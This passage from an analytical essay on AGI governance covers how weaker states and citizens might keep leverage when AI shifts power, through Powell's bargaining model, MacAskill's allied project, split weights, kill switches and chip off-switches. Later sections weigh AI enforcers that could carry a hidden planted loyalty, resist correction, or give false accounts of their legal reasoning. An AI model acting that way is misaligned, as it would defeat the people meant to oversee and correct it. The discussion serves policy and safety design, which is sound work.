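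States have weaker protection of this kind, because international courts generally need a government's consent to hear a case and nobody can make a powerful state obey a ruling. The objection that rights can last after their holders are no longer needed is therefore much stronger for citizens of a working democracy than for the eight smaller founders of MacAskill's project.

### Could AI remove the need?

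*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) makes the clearest economic case for the replacement premise. It models an economy in which AGI can do every kind of work given enough computing power, and the supply of computing power keeps growing. Some work, such as producing energy, is a "bottleneck", because the economy cannot keep growing without more of it. Other work, such as hospitality or crafts, is "supplementary". Computers eventually take on every kind of bottleneck work, though people may still do some of it alongside them, and people keep some of the supplementary work.

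In this economy, a worker's pay cannot exceed the cost of the computing power that could replace them. Wages stay positive and are on average higher than before AGI, but they stop growing with the economy, so labour's share of national income falls towards zero.

The ratio of human to machine computing power sets an upper limit on labour's share of income. If replacing one person takes 10¹⁶ operations per second, the lower end of the estimates of the brain's computing power that Restrepo cites, replacing 8 billion people would take 8 × 10²⁵. He puts the world's current capacity at about 10²¹, still far too low for this limit to matter.

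| World computing capacity, in operations per second | Upper limit on the labour share |
|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | 44% |
| 10²⁷ | 7% |
| 10²⁸ | 0.8% |

Computing capacity grew a thousandfold between 1980 and 2007, so reaching 10²⁷ at that pace would take more than 50 years. Better algorithms would make the labour share fall sooner. If a computer could match a worker using a thousandth as much computing power, the same fall would require only a thousandth of the capacity.

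Workers' bargaining power depends more on how people and machines combine in production than on the wage. Economists often model today's economy by multiplying labour and capital together, so output would fall to zero if everybody stopped work. In Restrepo's AGI economy, the contributions of people and machines are added instead, so if labour's share of income were 1%, a general strike would reduce output by 1%.

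Kulveit and colleagues extend the replacement argument to taxes, security and law. A government that raised most of its money from AI profits would, like an oil state, depend less on taxing its citizens. Automated police could predict protests and stop them early, and automated soldiers would not refuse orders out of sympathy with the crowd. If AI systems drafted and interpreted the laws, citizens might no longer understand them well enough to object.

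This could happen without a hostile AI or a coup. Companies and governments that keep people in charge may lose to competitors that do not, and the winners can use their money to influence politics and public opinion. The paper describes plausible mechanisms but does not estimate how likely they are or how quickly they would work.

#### How much work would have to remain

Economists disagree about whether the labour share would fall to zero. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) takes its name from the observation that physical skills, such as moving around a cluttered room, are often harder for computers than abstract reasoning. If machines can never do one essential kind of physical work, and physical and mental work combine in the standard multiplicative way, the labour share settles at the weight of physical work in production. With a weight of 30%, workers keep 30% of income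 however powerful computers become.

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) reaches a similar result. If AI can do some essential tasks but not others, people move into the others, and labour's share of income eventually recovers. If AI can do all of them, labour's share falls to zero and the owners of physical capital, such as computers and robots, receive nearly all income.

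Even if workers kept a share of national income, that would not give everyone leverage. The technicians who kept the data centres running might be able to stop the economy, but they could use that power for themselves. A retired teacher, or an office worker whose job had gone, would benefit only if the technicians took up their cause.

People might also keep their influence by owning capital, but ownership would have to spread much more widely, because it is now far more concentrated than income. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, when everybody has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. Growiec and colleagues cite American figures of 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and above 0.9 for shares in listed companies. Wide ownership would give people an income that did not depend on their work. But shares are legal rights too, so shareholders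 would still need somebody to enforce them.

#### The need for smaller states

The labour share matters much less between states. The United States listens to the Netherlands because it needs ASML's chip-making machines, not because it needs Dutch workers in general. It could stop needing those machines while most Dutch people still had jobs.

Forethought suggests that other countries could threaten war or withhold essential chip-making components unless a leading AI project shared its model. A project that included every country in the chip supply chain would be harder for outsiders to pressure in this way.

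### Why a promise to renegotiate may not hold

The stronger party could try to reassure the others by promising to renegotiate fairly whatever happens, but it would have to keep that promise when breaking it had become profitable. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, worked out when this problem makes bargaining fail.

In his model, two sides divide a pie of size 1 every year. Next year's pie is worth *δ* times as much as this year's, where *δ* is slightly below 1, so the whole series is worth *B* = 1/(1 − *δ*). Each side can use force, which destroys part of the pie. *M*₁(*t*) and *M*₂(*t*) are what sides 1 and 2 could secure by force in year *t*. Side 1 is becoming stronger.

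Side 1 wants to persuade side 2 not to fight while side 2 still has the advantage. It can hand over the whole of this year's pie. It can also promise part of the later pies, but nobody will believe a promise that leaves side 1 with less than it could take by force next year. Its best credible offer is therefore 1 + *δ*[*B* − *M*₁(*t*+1)]. If side 2 could secure more than that by fighting now, it will fight. Rearranged, the condition is

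*δM*₁(*t*+1) − *M*₁(*t*) > *B* − [*M*₁(*t*) + *M*₂(*t*)].

The left side measures how fast power is shifting, and the right side is the surplus from avoiding a fight. Bargaining fails when the shift in one period is larger than the surplus.

Suppose a country that leads in AI and a group of allies are dividing 10 units, with *δ* at 0.9, and a fight would destroy 20% of the units. The leader would have a 30% chance of winning a fight today, but a 90% chance a year from now, after a burst of AI progress.

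| | This year | Next year |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's chance of winning | 30% | 90% |
| What the leader could secure by force | 2.4 | 7.2 |
| What the allies could secure by force | 5.6 | 0.8 |

The shift is 0.9 × 7.2 − 2.4, or about 4.1, which exceeds the surplus of 2. The leader may promise to keep giving the allies 70% of the pie, but that would leave it with 3 units next year, when it could take 7.2. The allies can count on at most about 3.5, so they would do better to fight now for 5.6. If the leader's chance of winning rose only to 50%, it could credibly offer them 6.4, and they would have no reason to fight.

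In an AI agreement, "fighting" could mean cutting off chip supplies or sabotaging data centres. Allies that sign an interim agreement with a review in five years are choosing not to do these things while they would still work. If they foresee the shift in power, they may reject the agreement or act against the project early. If they do not, they keep the right to renegotiate but lose most of what they could have gained by using it.

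The bargain can survive a larger shift when a fight would be more destructive. When both sides care almost as much about the future as the present, Powell's condition for the bargain to fail reduces to *Δ*(1 − *d*) > *d*, where *Δ* is the rise in the leader's chance of winning and *d* is the share of the pie that fighting destroys.

| Share of the pie that fighting destroys | Rise in the leader's chance of winning that makes bargaining fail |
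|---|---|
| 2% | More than 2 percentage points |
| 10% | More than 11 points |
| 20% | More than 25 points |
| 40% | More than 67 points |
| 50% or more | No rise is large enough |

Powell acknowledges in a later chapter, *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, that his condition seems to need a very large shift in power. A side that is falling behind can usually make up some of the difference by spending more on arms. This is a good reason to doubt that ordinary changes in power often cause wars, but it is less reassuring for an intelligence explosion, when the followers might have no time to catch up. Forethought also speculates that a project with superintelligence could disarm other military powers without bloodshed. A victory that destroyed so little would put the two sides near the top of the table, where even a small shift meets Powell's condition.

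#### Who could enforce the promise

Powell's model assumes that nobody can make either side keep its word. That is roughly true between great powers, but much less true for citizens of a country with independent courts, unless the courts' power depends on people whom AI has replaced.

AI might even make promises easier to enforce. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), the legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed that developers design AI agents to refuse illegal actions. If automated soldiers and officials worked this way, a government could not use them to cancel an election. This would remove one of the main dangers that Kulveit and colleagues describe, but only if the government could not retrain the systems or change the law they follow. For treaties, states would also have to agree on whose interpretation the systems should accept.

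#### Would sharing become too cheap to refuse?

The stronger party may also have little reason to break its promise if AI makes it extremely rich. If its economy doubled every year for five years, 5% of its output would be 1.6 times its entire output at the start. It could then make all its allies much richer than before at little cost to itself.

This is probably the best reason to expect that people would live well after such a shift, but it does not show that the revision right would still matter. If the leader gives money because it can easily afford to, the beneficiaries would have received it without the right, and the leader can stop whenever it likes. Wealth also makes it easier to give up money than to give up control, since a leader that gives away half the votes in an AI project loses the same share of control however rich it is. Kulveit and colleagues add that AI systems might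 compete with people for land, energy and raw materials, in which case generosity would become more expensive.

### Too fast to stop, or too slow to notice

The deadline in MacAskill's draft falls up to five years after AGI, and an intelligence explosion could overturn the balance of power well before then. A slower shift would give the beneficiaries more time, but it would not necessarily protect them. In the example above, suppose the leader's chance of winning rises by ten percentage points a year, from 30% to 90% over six years. The yearly shift is never larger than 0.5, well below the surplus of 2, so the allies never have a reason to fight. But the amount they could secure by force still falls from 5.6 to 0.8. If the two sides split the surplus equally each time they renegotiate, the allies' share falls from 6.6 units to 1.8. Gradual change prevents open conflict but still empties the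 right, because each new deal is slightly worse for the allies than the last.

People might not notice this happening, because the usual signs of prosperity could all be good. Kulveit and colleagues describe a stage of "relative disempowerment", in which the economy grows, public services improve and people become richer while their influence declines. Elections continue, but politicians rely on AI systems for advice about which laws to pass and how to write them.

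*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) shows how wages could mislead people in this way. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily employers can replace workers with AI. More AI raises labour's share of income if the elasticity is below 1 and lowers it if the elasticity is above 1. But with the model's estimates for the rest of the economy, more AI raises wages as long as the elasticity is below about 3. Between 1 and about 3, workers would see their pay rise while their share of income, and probably their bargaining power, fell.

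Several economists expect the change to be slow. In *Discussion*, a reply to Restrepo, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) point out that a computer may be able to do a job long before it can do it more cheaply than a person. They cite an analysis of visual tasks, such as inspecting products, which found that employing people would remain worthwhile for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. That analysis covered computer-vision systems, and companies may adopt general-purpose AI faster because it does not need a new system for each task. Thompson and colleagues also doubt that the supply of computing power will keep growing at its past rate. But they warn that inequality could give the shareholders of AGI companies overwhelming political power, which could change how the economy distributes income well before AI replaces most workers.

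Slow adoption of AI protects workers better than it protects smaller states. Workers keep their leverage until AI has spread through offices, hospitals and building sites. A leading state may be able to stop depending on its allies well before then, because it could gain a decisive lead in weapons or cyber operations, or build its own chip industry, while most of its economy still ran on human work.

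If two AI powers are closely matched, each has reason to court smaller states, which can then bargain with both. Within each country, however, Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to be one of the pressures that push governments and companies to replace people with AI. A close race between the United States and China might therefore help Japan's government get better terms from Washington while weakening the position of workers in all three countries.

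### The evidence so far

AI has not yet removed the need for human work. Writing in September 2026, Growiec and colleagues called its economic effects disappointing outside narrow uses such as coding and telemarketing. They attributed this to slow adoption and to the time companies take to reorganise around a new technology. They still considered a massive transformation possible soon.

American workers' share of income has fallen, but mostly for reasons other than AI. Kulveit and colleagues put it at around 60% of GDP for over a century. On the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' narrower measure, which covers businesses outside farming, it was above 60% in the 1990s and about 54% in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Most of that fall came before 2015, too early for today's AI to have caused it. The decline is small compared with the one Restrepo describes.

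The signs of an effect on young workers are clearer. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found in 2025 that employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by 16% relative to less exposed work, while employment of experienced workers in the same jobs held steady. Irwin and colleagues report this as a 16% rise in unemployment, which is a different measure. Higher interest rates and overhiring by technology companies during the pandemic may explain some of the fall.

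Layoffs are a weaker guide because employers may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, and because layoff counts miss companies that stop hiring without laying anyone off. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted about 1.2 million job cuts that American employers announced in 2025. Employers blamed AI for about 55,000 of them, or under 5%.

These figures are relevant only to the replacement premise as it applies within a society. They suggest that most American workers still have the leverage they would lose if the premise came true. They do not measure how much the United States still needs its allies' chips, and they cannot test the commitment premise, which concerns what a much stronger party would do later.

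How much AI contributes to AI research matters to the timing premise, because that contribution would drive any intelligence explosion. In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers. On average, they used Claude in about 60% of their work and estimated that it made them 50% more productive, but more than half said they could fully delegate at most a fifth of their work. These were personal estimates, and people often misjudge how much time a tool saves them. Models have become much more capable since then.

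Research at a few companies could therefore change long before ordinary jobs do. Beneficiaries who watch only wages and unemployment to decide when to reopen an agreement may not see a change until after the companies' most important work has stopped depending on people.

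## Designs that leave the weaker side holding something

Beneficiaries who might notice a shift in power too late need to set up protections beforehand that will keep working afterwards. In the earlier example, the beneficiary's share of 100 fell to 10 under Nash's rule because without a deal it would get 5 and the stronger party 85. If the stronger party had already handed over an asset worth 20, the beneficiary's walk-away payoff would rise to 25 and the stronger party's would fall to 65, so the beneficiary's share would be 30. The beneficiary would also get 30 if it owned nothing extra but had a kill switch, meaning it could cut the stronger party's payoff from 85 to 45 by withholding its cooperation.

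### Owning an asset and being owed a payment

From October 1992 the Russian government gave almost every citizen a voucher with a face value of 10,000 roubles. People could exchange it for shares in state companies, put it into an investment fund or sell it. According to Forethought, most people were struggling with hyperinflation, knew little about shares and sold almost immediately for trivial sums, and a few insiders ended up with the wealth. For most of the programme a voucher cost between about $5 and $20. Even at $20 each, all 148 million vouchers would have cost only about $3 billion, although Russia had the world's largest gas reserves.

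A family that needed food had good reason to sell, so ignorance was not the only reason for the low prices. Cheap sales explain only part of the concentration of wealth. The rules let managers and employees buy a controlling stake in most companies on favourable terms. In 1995 the government pledged stakes in some of its most valuable companies to banks in return for loans that it never repaid. One bank gained control of the oil company Yukos this way for about $300 million, and within two years the company was worth several billion on the stock market. Russians who had kept their vouchers could not prevent any of this, and many who had put them into investment funds lost everything when the funds collapsed.

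In 1976 Alaska created a savings fund for part of its oil revenue, and since 1982 it has paid residents a yearly dividend from the fund's earnings. Residents cannot sell their future dividends, so nobody could lose them the way Russians lost their vouchers. The state constitution protects the fund's principal, but only an ordinary law sets the dividend. In a 1999 advisory vote, 83% of voters opposed spending some of the earnings on government, and for years afterwards politicians left the dividend alone.

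In 2016, after falling oil prices opened a budget gap of more than $3 billion, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for the dividend, so each resident received $1,022 instead of roughly $2,050. A state senator and two former senators sued, arguing that the law made the payment automatic. The Alaska Supreme Court ruled in 2017 that the constitution does not allow automatic spending of this kind, so the dividend has to compete for money in each year's budget and the governor can veto it. The old formula remained in the law, but the state paid less than the formula amount every year through 2025. The 2025 dividend was $1,000, the same as the first one in 1982, but with about a third of the buying power.

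| | Russia's vouchers | Alaska's dividend |
|---|---|---|
| What people held | A claim they could exchange for shares | A yearly payment set by an ordinary law |
| Could they sell it? | Yes, at once | No |
| Who had to act for them to keep it? | Nobody | The legislature and the governor, every year |
| How they lost value | Cheap sales, failed funds and insider deals | A veto, then smaller budgets |

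Someone who owns an asset keeps it unless the government seizes or taxes it, and the government may have to defend a seizure in court. A payment the government owes is much easier to cut, because the government can cut it by simply not paying. Alaska's fund held roughly $80 billion in 2025, or about $108,000 for each resident. If residents had owned it in equal shares, a 5% return would have paid each of them about $5,400 that year. But the fund's earnings now pay for much of the state's government, so residents do get something for the money they gave up.

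A design could combine ownership with Alaska's ban on selling. For example, a trust might hold shares in each person's name, pay out the income automatically and forbid sales for 20 years. Forethought suggests a looser limit for deals about future wealth, such as letting people stake no more than 10% of their eventual claim.

A neutral party can also hold the asset. The 1981 agreement that ended the Iran hostage crisis moved $1 billion of Iran's frozen money into an account at a Dutch bank, to pay Americans who won claims against Iran before a tribunal in The Hague. Over the following decades Americans received more than $2 billion, although the two governments had no diplomatic relations. Iran also promised to refill the account whenever it fell below $500 million, but from late 1992 it let the balance stay below that level. The money already deposited therefore protected claimants better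 than Iran's promise to add more.

Property has two weaknesses in an agreement about AGI. It is only valuable while someone enforces the owner's title, and a state with a decisive strategic advantage could ignore that title. Its value may also lag behind economic growth. If output grows 32-fold in five years, an asset worth 20% of today's economy will be worth 0.6% of the later one unless its value grows too. Beneficiaries would therefore do better with a share of the AI project than a share of existing industries.

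### Access to a model or a copy of it

States that use another country's AI are mostly in the position of Alaska's residents, because the provider can stop the service. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) recounts that the company disabled the models for everyone because it could not quickly tell foreign users from domestic ones. Businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning and had no contractual remedy.

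A state with its own copy of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, could have kept running it. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that smaller states negotiate guarantees of access, build the capacity to run models domestically, and keep open-weight models, which anyone can download, as a reserve. They cite a test in which British and American government institutes evaluated Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. On a simulated attack on a corporate network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models, which the testers ran without their usual safeguards. It finished the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest American models finished it six or seven times.

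A downloaded model is useful but behind the best models, and it falls further behind each year unless its owner can replace it. The owner also needs chips to run it. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the cost of training a leading model grows two to three and a half times each year, and they think only a handful of states could keep up.

An allied AI project would have to decide where its model runs. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes two options. The project could run the model centrally for all members, or it could transfer the weights to licensed companies or agencies in each country. Local copies would protect members much better against being cut off, but they would also make theft easier, because every copy is another target for spies.

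### Kill switches and split weights

MacAskill's proposal is meant to give the founding countries some of the protection of a local copy without letting any of them take the model for itself. Half of the project's data centres would be in the United States and the rest in other founding countries, and the leaders of all nine founding countries would have access to kill switches. The project would also encrypt the weights and give each founder a part, so that nobody could unlock them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. Forethought explains that both devices are intended to stop the United States from taking over the data centres once they have produced AGI.

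Cryptographers have known how to split a key in this way since 1979, when Adi Shamir published a method that MacAskill mentions as one option. Suppose any two holders should be able to recover a secret number, 7. The organiser draws a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as *y* = 7 + 3*x*, and gives each holder one point on it: (1, 10), (2, 13), (3, 16) and so on. Any two holders can draw the line from their points and find 7. One holder alone learns nothing, because lines through a single point can cross the axis anywhere. If six of nine holders must agree, the organiser uses a curve that takes at least six points to determine.

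Each of the nine founding countries would hold one part of the key, so the United States would have only one part despite holding 52% of the votes. Any six founders could unlock the model, even without the United States, and any four could keep it locked. Six allies could then run the model in the data centres on their own soil, which would give them a real alternative to a deal with Washington.

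A kill switch is cruder, because using it deprives both the stronger party and the country that uses it of the project's benefits. New Zealand might plausibly use it to stop a military takeover, but hardly anyone would believe that it would shut down the world's most valuable AI system to gain another percentage point of the votes. The switch therefore protects the founders from seizure more than it helps them renegotiate.

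Giving every founder a switch also increases the risk of accidents. If each of the nine governments has a 1% chance a year of pulling its switch by mistake, in a panic or because hackers have got in, the chance that at least one does so within five years is about 36%. If three governments had to act in the same year, and their mistakes were independent, the chance would fall to about 0.04%. But the founders would then have to coordinate again, possibly within hours.

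MacAskill doubts that the United States would accept switches that let others shut down everything. He mentions a milder version in which each founder owns a fixed fraction of the chips and can destroy only its own. If the allies owned half of the chips and destroyed them, the United States would still have the other half.

### Who could vote the safeguards away

If the United States could change the rules by itself, it would not have to break any locks. MacAskill's draft treaty gives it 52% of the equity and the eight other founders 15% between them. Another 10% is reserved for countries in good standing, meaning those that keep to the project's limits on training AI, and the remaining 23% is for sale to other countries and to companies. Votes are proportional to equity, except that companies cannot vote. Major decisions, including amendments, need two-thirds of the vote share.

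The United States can therefore block any amendment. It may also be able to pass one alone, depending on how the treaty counts shares that cannot vote, which the draft does not settle. The results below assume that the countries in good standing vote their reserved 10%.

| Who holds the 23% | How the treaty counts it | American share of the count | Could the US pass an amendment alone? | Could the eight other founders block one? |
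|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other countries | As ordinary votes | 52% | No | No |
| Companies | In the total, although they cannot vote | 52% | No | Yes |
| Companies | Not at all | 67.5% | Yes | No |
| Nobody yet | Not at all | 67.5% | Yes | No |

If companies buy the whole 23% and their shares do not count, the total falls from 100 to 77, and 52 out of 77 is just over two-thirds. If their shares do count, supporters of an amendment can get at most 62 votes without the eight founders, and they need about 67. Whether the eight have a veto or no influence at all would therefore depend on one unwritten counting rule.

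The project would also sell the 23% in stages. If unsold shares do not count, the United States would start with more than two-thirds of the votes and could amend the treaty alone until other countries had bought more than one percentage point. If the reserved 10% does not carry votes either, the American share would be even larger.

The proposal's summary contains a better rule, under which major decisions need both a two-thirds majority and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members, or six of the nine. The United States would then need five of the eight others, and any four of them could block it. The draft treaty text omits this requirement, along with the kill switches and the split weights. MacAskill presents the whole plan as work in progress and expects many of its details to be wrong, but founders who relied on the treaty text alone would have far weaker protection than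 the summary suggests.

Adding the founders' rule to the text would fix most of this if the rule also covered changes to itself, but another gap would remain. Members promise not to train a model with more than 10²⁷ operations, a measure of total computing, without the project's approval. The draft does not list this approval as a major decision, so on a plain reading the United States could use its simple majority to approve its own separate AI programme.

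The draft also has no fallback if the deadline for definitive arrangements passes. If the interim terms continued, the Americans would keep their majority. If they lapsed, the draft leaves open who would get the model and the data centres, and each government would probably keep what was on its soil. Split weights could fill part of this gap. As long as no founder had an unlocked copy, the model would be unusable until six of them agreed on what to do next.

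### Could engineers build the locks?

Splitting an encryption key among the founders is easy, but it protects the model's weights only in storage. The chips have to decrypt the weights to run the model, and whoever operates the machines may be able to copy them then. Once an unauthorised copy exists, the other founders can't block its use by withholding their parts of the key.

Some chips can run a program inside a sealed area that even the machine's owner is not supposed to see. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated 20 mechanisms for controlling AI hardware by how close they are to use, and found that the sealed areas on AI chips did not yet protect work spread over several chips, while the largest models need hundreds or thousands. Researchers have also repeatedly broken into Intel's version of the technology.

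| Mechanism | Readiness |
|---|---|
| Inspecting data centres in person | Usable now |
| Checking a chip's location by timing its signals | Near-term, using software |
| Off-switches built into chips | Needs research and development |
| Training runs that need several governments' cryptographic approval | Speculative, with no prototype |

The approval system in the last row is the closest to what MacAskill's founders would need. Ansari notes that nobody has settled who would manage the keys or what should happen when a signatory does not respond.

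In *Unextractable Protocol Models*, Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid the copying problem by never putting the whole model in one place. They cut a model into consecutive stages and gave each to a different participant, who passes its results to the next. A participant could still collect the stages one at a time by leaving and rejoining under new names, so the system regularly scrambles the output of one stage with a random transformation *T* and builds the reverse, *T*⁻¹, into the next stage. The two cancel out, so the model works as before, but a stage copied before a scrambling no longer fits one copied after it.

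After 10,000 such changes, two models with about half a billion and one billion parameters performed almost exactly as before. A change every 30 seconds made a model run about 3% slower. The best attack the researchers report, which retrains mismatched stages until they fit, took at least 60% as much data as training a model from scratch.

The method has three limits in a treaty between governments. It has been tested only on models far smaller than the leading ones. It also assumes that no participant has a large share of the computing power, whereas the United States would host half of the project's. Because the participants are known governments, the project might get around this second limit by permanently assigning some stages to machines outside the United States, though nobody has tested that. Finally, the cost of the retraining attack is a weak barrier to a superpower, which could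 probably afford to train the whole model from scratch.

Locking the weights does not restrict the knowledge of how to build them. The project would hire companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind to develop the model, and their engineers could help the American government build another one. The founders' control of the existing model would then give them only the leverage that comes from the time and money needed to replace it.

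#### Chips that need permission to run

Controlling the chips could also slow a replacement. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes a chip design with thousands of tiny security circuits, each of which controls some essential operation. Each circuit generates a random number and sends it out, and whoever holds the authorising key signs it to give the circuit an allowance of operations. When the allowance runs out, the circuit stops working and the chip fails. Ten thousand of these circuits would take up about 0.5% of the transistors in Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip.

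Like ownership, the design shifts the burden of action to the stronger party. An ordinary kill switch has to send a signal to the machines, so an operator can block it by disconnecting them. Under Petrie's design, disconnecting the machines stops them. Several governments could share the authorising key, so the stronger party would need their renewed consent every few days. They could also respond to a minor breach by granting shorter or smaller allowances, which would slow the project down instead of ending it.

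Petrie designed the system mainly to stop a well-funded private group from secretly unlocking stolen chips. A government that helps design and make the chips is much harder to stop, because it could add a hidden way around the circuits. Petrie suggests auditing the design and taking apart a sample of finished chips to check them. The key holders could also abuse their power. Ansari expects many states to refuse chips that a foreign authority can turn off, and considers that a greater obstacle than the engineering.

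Time may be the hardest constraint. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms and another four years to deploy them widely, or five and a half to eight years in total. Older chips without the circuits would still work, so if AGI arrived before the new chips had replaced them, the founders would not have this protection.

Cutting the electricity is a simpler option. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that a data centre without enough power cannot train a large model, and that outsiders can probably check this from its power use or heat. Any government can cut the power to data centres on its own soil without special hardware. The data centres hosted by the eight other founders would therefore protect them more reliably than any switch in Virginia or Texas, just as ground stations protected Intelsat's members.

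### Growing in step

Two great powers may each be too strong for the other to control with a switch or a vote. Forethought suggests that they could instead agree to grow at the same rate, monitor each other, and punish small violations before they add up. This works only if each side can see what the other is doing, both care enough about future cooperation, and no single violation is large enough to decide the contest. The nuclear arms treaties between Washington and Moscow worked similarly. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defences so that each side stayed vulnerable to the other.

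Small steps make it possible to punish violations. Suppose a side that cheats makes a one-off gain but loses 1 unit of cooperation in every later period, and each side values the next period at 90% of the present one. The future losses add up to 0.9 / (1 − 0.9) = 9 units, so a violation that gains less than 9 units leaves the cheat worse off. But if a violation gives the cheat a decisive advantage, nobody can punish it afterwards, so the future losses are zero however much the cheat values the future.

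The lead a cheat can gain depends on how long the other side takes to notice. Suppose both sides have promised to double their computing power every year, and one secretly doubles it every six months. If the other side notices after three months, the cheat is 19% ahead. If the treaty allows a doubling every month and the cheat doubles every two weeks, it is eight times ahead after the same three months. An agreement that works at today's pace could therefore fail in an intelligence explosion, unless the parties also slowed their growth.

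#### Finding hidden chips

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how well inspectors could check an agreement of this kind. It divides the job into watching known data centres, tracking new chips from the factory, and finding hidden chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could manage the first two, because a handful of companies make the most advanced chips and inspectors can, in the worst case, shut a known data centre down. Finding hidden chips is the weak point, because smaller sites look like ordinary buildings.

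Satellites can reliably spot a data centre that uses more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. The research group Epoch AI located sites that held 15% of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips, and traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that owned them. It attributed about 1.1 million of the rest to China and about 3.4 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners, so at least hundreds of thousands of chips have no known owner. Epoch AI looked only for large sites, and spy agencies and inspectors could do better than a group limited to public information.

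The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban more than 16 H100s, or equivalent chips, outside monitored sites. Satellites can reliably detect only stocks about 600 times that size, so the treaty would have to rely on sales records, informants and surprise inspections to find smaller ones. As algorithms improve, a smaller hidden stock will be enough for a dangerous system. Tracking chips from the factory before a large unrecorded stock builds up would help more than searching for it later.

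Balanced growth between the United States and China would not by itself protect smaller states, because both powers could still move further ahead of the Netherlands or Japan. Smaller states would benefit if each power would lose too much by ignoring them, or if the agreement also fixed their share.

### AI that enforces the terms against its builder

A stronger party can gain from being able to bind itself. In the earlier example based on Powell's model, the allies would fight because the leader could not make them a credible offer. If the leader could make a binding promise, the two sides could split the 2 units that fighting destroys, and each would end up with 1 more than they would by fighting.

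Forethought proposes that each side could hand some decisions to AI systems that enforce the deal even against the government that built them. Such a system might retaliate in proportion to the other side's violation, or damage its own side's assets if its own government broke the terms. The Soviet Union's Dead Hand, meant to launch nuclear missiles even if an attack had killed the country's leaders, was a much cruder system of this kind.

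*Treaty-Following AI* proposes a milder version that extends the idea of law-following AI to treaties. A state's AI agents would carry out its instructions unless doing so would break a designated treaty. Before acting, an agent would identify the relevant clauses, interpret them, consult an arbitration body's rulings if the text was unclear, and refuse if the risk of a breach was too high. One purpose is to reassure states that are behind in AI, which might otherwise expect the leader to abandon its promises to share the benefits once it was far enough ahead.

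AI systems can already read treaties reasonably well. In 2025, researchers anonymously entered AI-written arguments in the Jessup competition, in which law students argue a fictional case before an international court. Judges gave the arguments average to superior scores, though they found the legal analysis weaker than the organisation and clarity. Models' explanations of how they reached a legal conclusion are sometimes false, which makes it hard to confirm that an agent is applying the treaty.

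Whether the agents read the treaty correctly also matters less than whether they stay in charge. The government that runs them could retrain them, change their hidden instructions or replace them with agents that obey every order. *Treaty-Following AI* acknowledges that each party would need a way to check that the other side's agents are still running with the agreed text. Forethought sees the same difficulty in its own proposal, because inspectors who cannot tell whether a state is hiding chips will also struggle to tell whether its enforcement system works as promised.

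This device could still help if combined with chips that need renewed permission to run. The key holders could refuse to authorise chips running anything but an approved version of the agent. The government would then have to defeat the hardware as well as retrain the AI. Inspectors would need to confirm which version was running without seeing military secrets, and the sealed areas on chips that might allow this do not yet work on a large scale.

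### A jointly built enforcer

The United States and China could also create an impartial military force that neither controls. Forethought imagines a force strong enough to deter either country from breaking their deal, commanded by AI systems that can only enforce the deal's terms. The historical objection to a world police force is that whoever captured it would rule everyone else. Forethought thinks AI might weaken this objection, because both sides would design the commanding systems together and could in principle make them tamper-proof and easy to verify.

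No great power has yet accepted even a modest version of such a design. Under Article 43 of the UN Charter, members are to make armed forces available to the Security Council through special agreements, but no member has ever signed one.

An AI enforcer is much harder to verify than an ordinary weapon. Inspectors can count missiles, but they cannot read an AI system's goals in its code, because developers do not write those goals line by line. As Scher and colleagues point out, nobody can say with certainty why a model made a particular choice or how it would act in situations unlike its training. A model could pass every joint test and still contain a hidden loyalty planted by one side's engineers. Before the enforcer became strong enough to resist correction, both governments would have to be confident that it had no such loyalty.

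The enforcer would also have to keep growing. If each power doubled its capabilities every year, an enforcer that didn't grow would lose half of its relative strength in one year and about 97% in five. It would need a steady supply of chips, energy and money from the governments it was policing, and either could weaken it by paying late. Unless it had its own factories and power stations, it would depend on those governments as much as Alaska's dividend depends on the state government.

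Forethought also discusses a slower route, in which rivals merge functions until conflict would hurt them both. Early members of the European Union did this with trade, competition policy and, for some of them, currency. Britain still left, but leaving took years of negotiation and was expensive, which is roughly the most this kind of integration can achieve. But the integration took decades, and an intelligence explosion might not allow that long.

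Governments could start with a joint body that holds something they can inspect directly, such as money in escrow or some of the keys that renew chip licences. It could expose a violation and penalize it immediately, but it could not win a war against either side. If one government captured it, the others would lose a safeguard, though the body would be too weak to rule them.

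## When it is safer to settle terms now

A joint body that holds escrowed money or chip keys protects beneficiaries only while the terms it enforces are good for them, and a renegotiation can make those terms worse. If the eight smaller founders of MacAskill's project had lost their leverage by the deadline, the United States could use the talks to cut their votes or remove their kill switches without breaching the treaty. In the earlier example of two parties dividing 100, a permanent and enforceable first deal would have kept the beneficiary's share at 45 instead of letting it fall to 10.

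An open clause therefore suits beneficiaries who expect to gain leverage, as Intelsat's European members did, and endangers those who expect to lose it.

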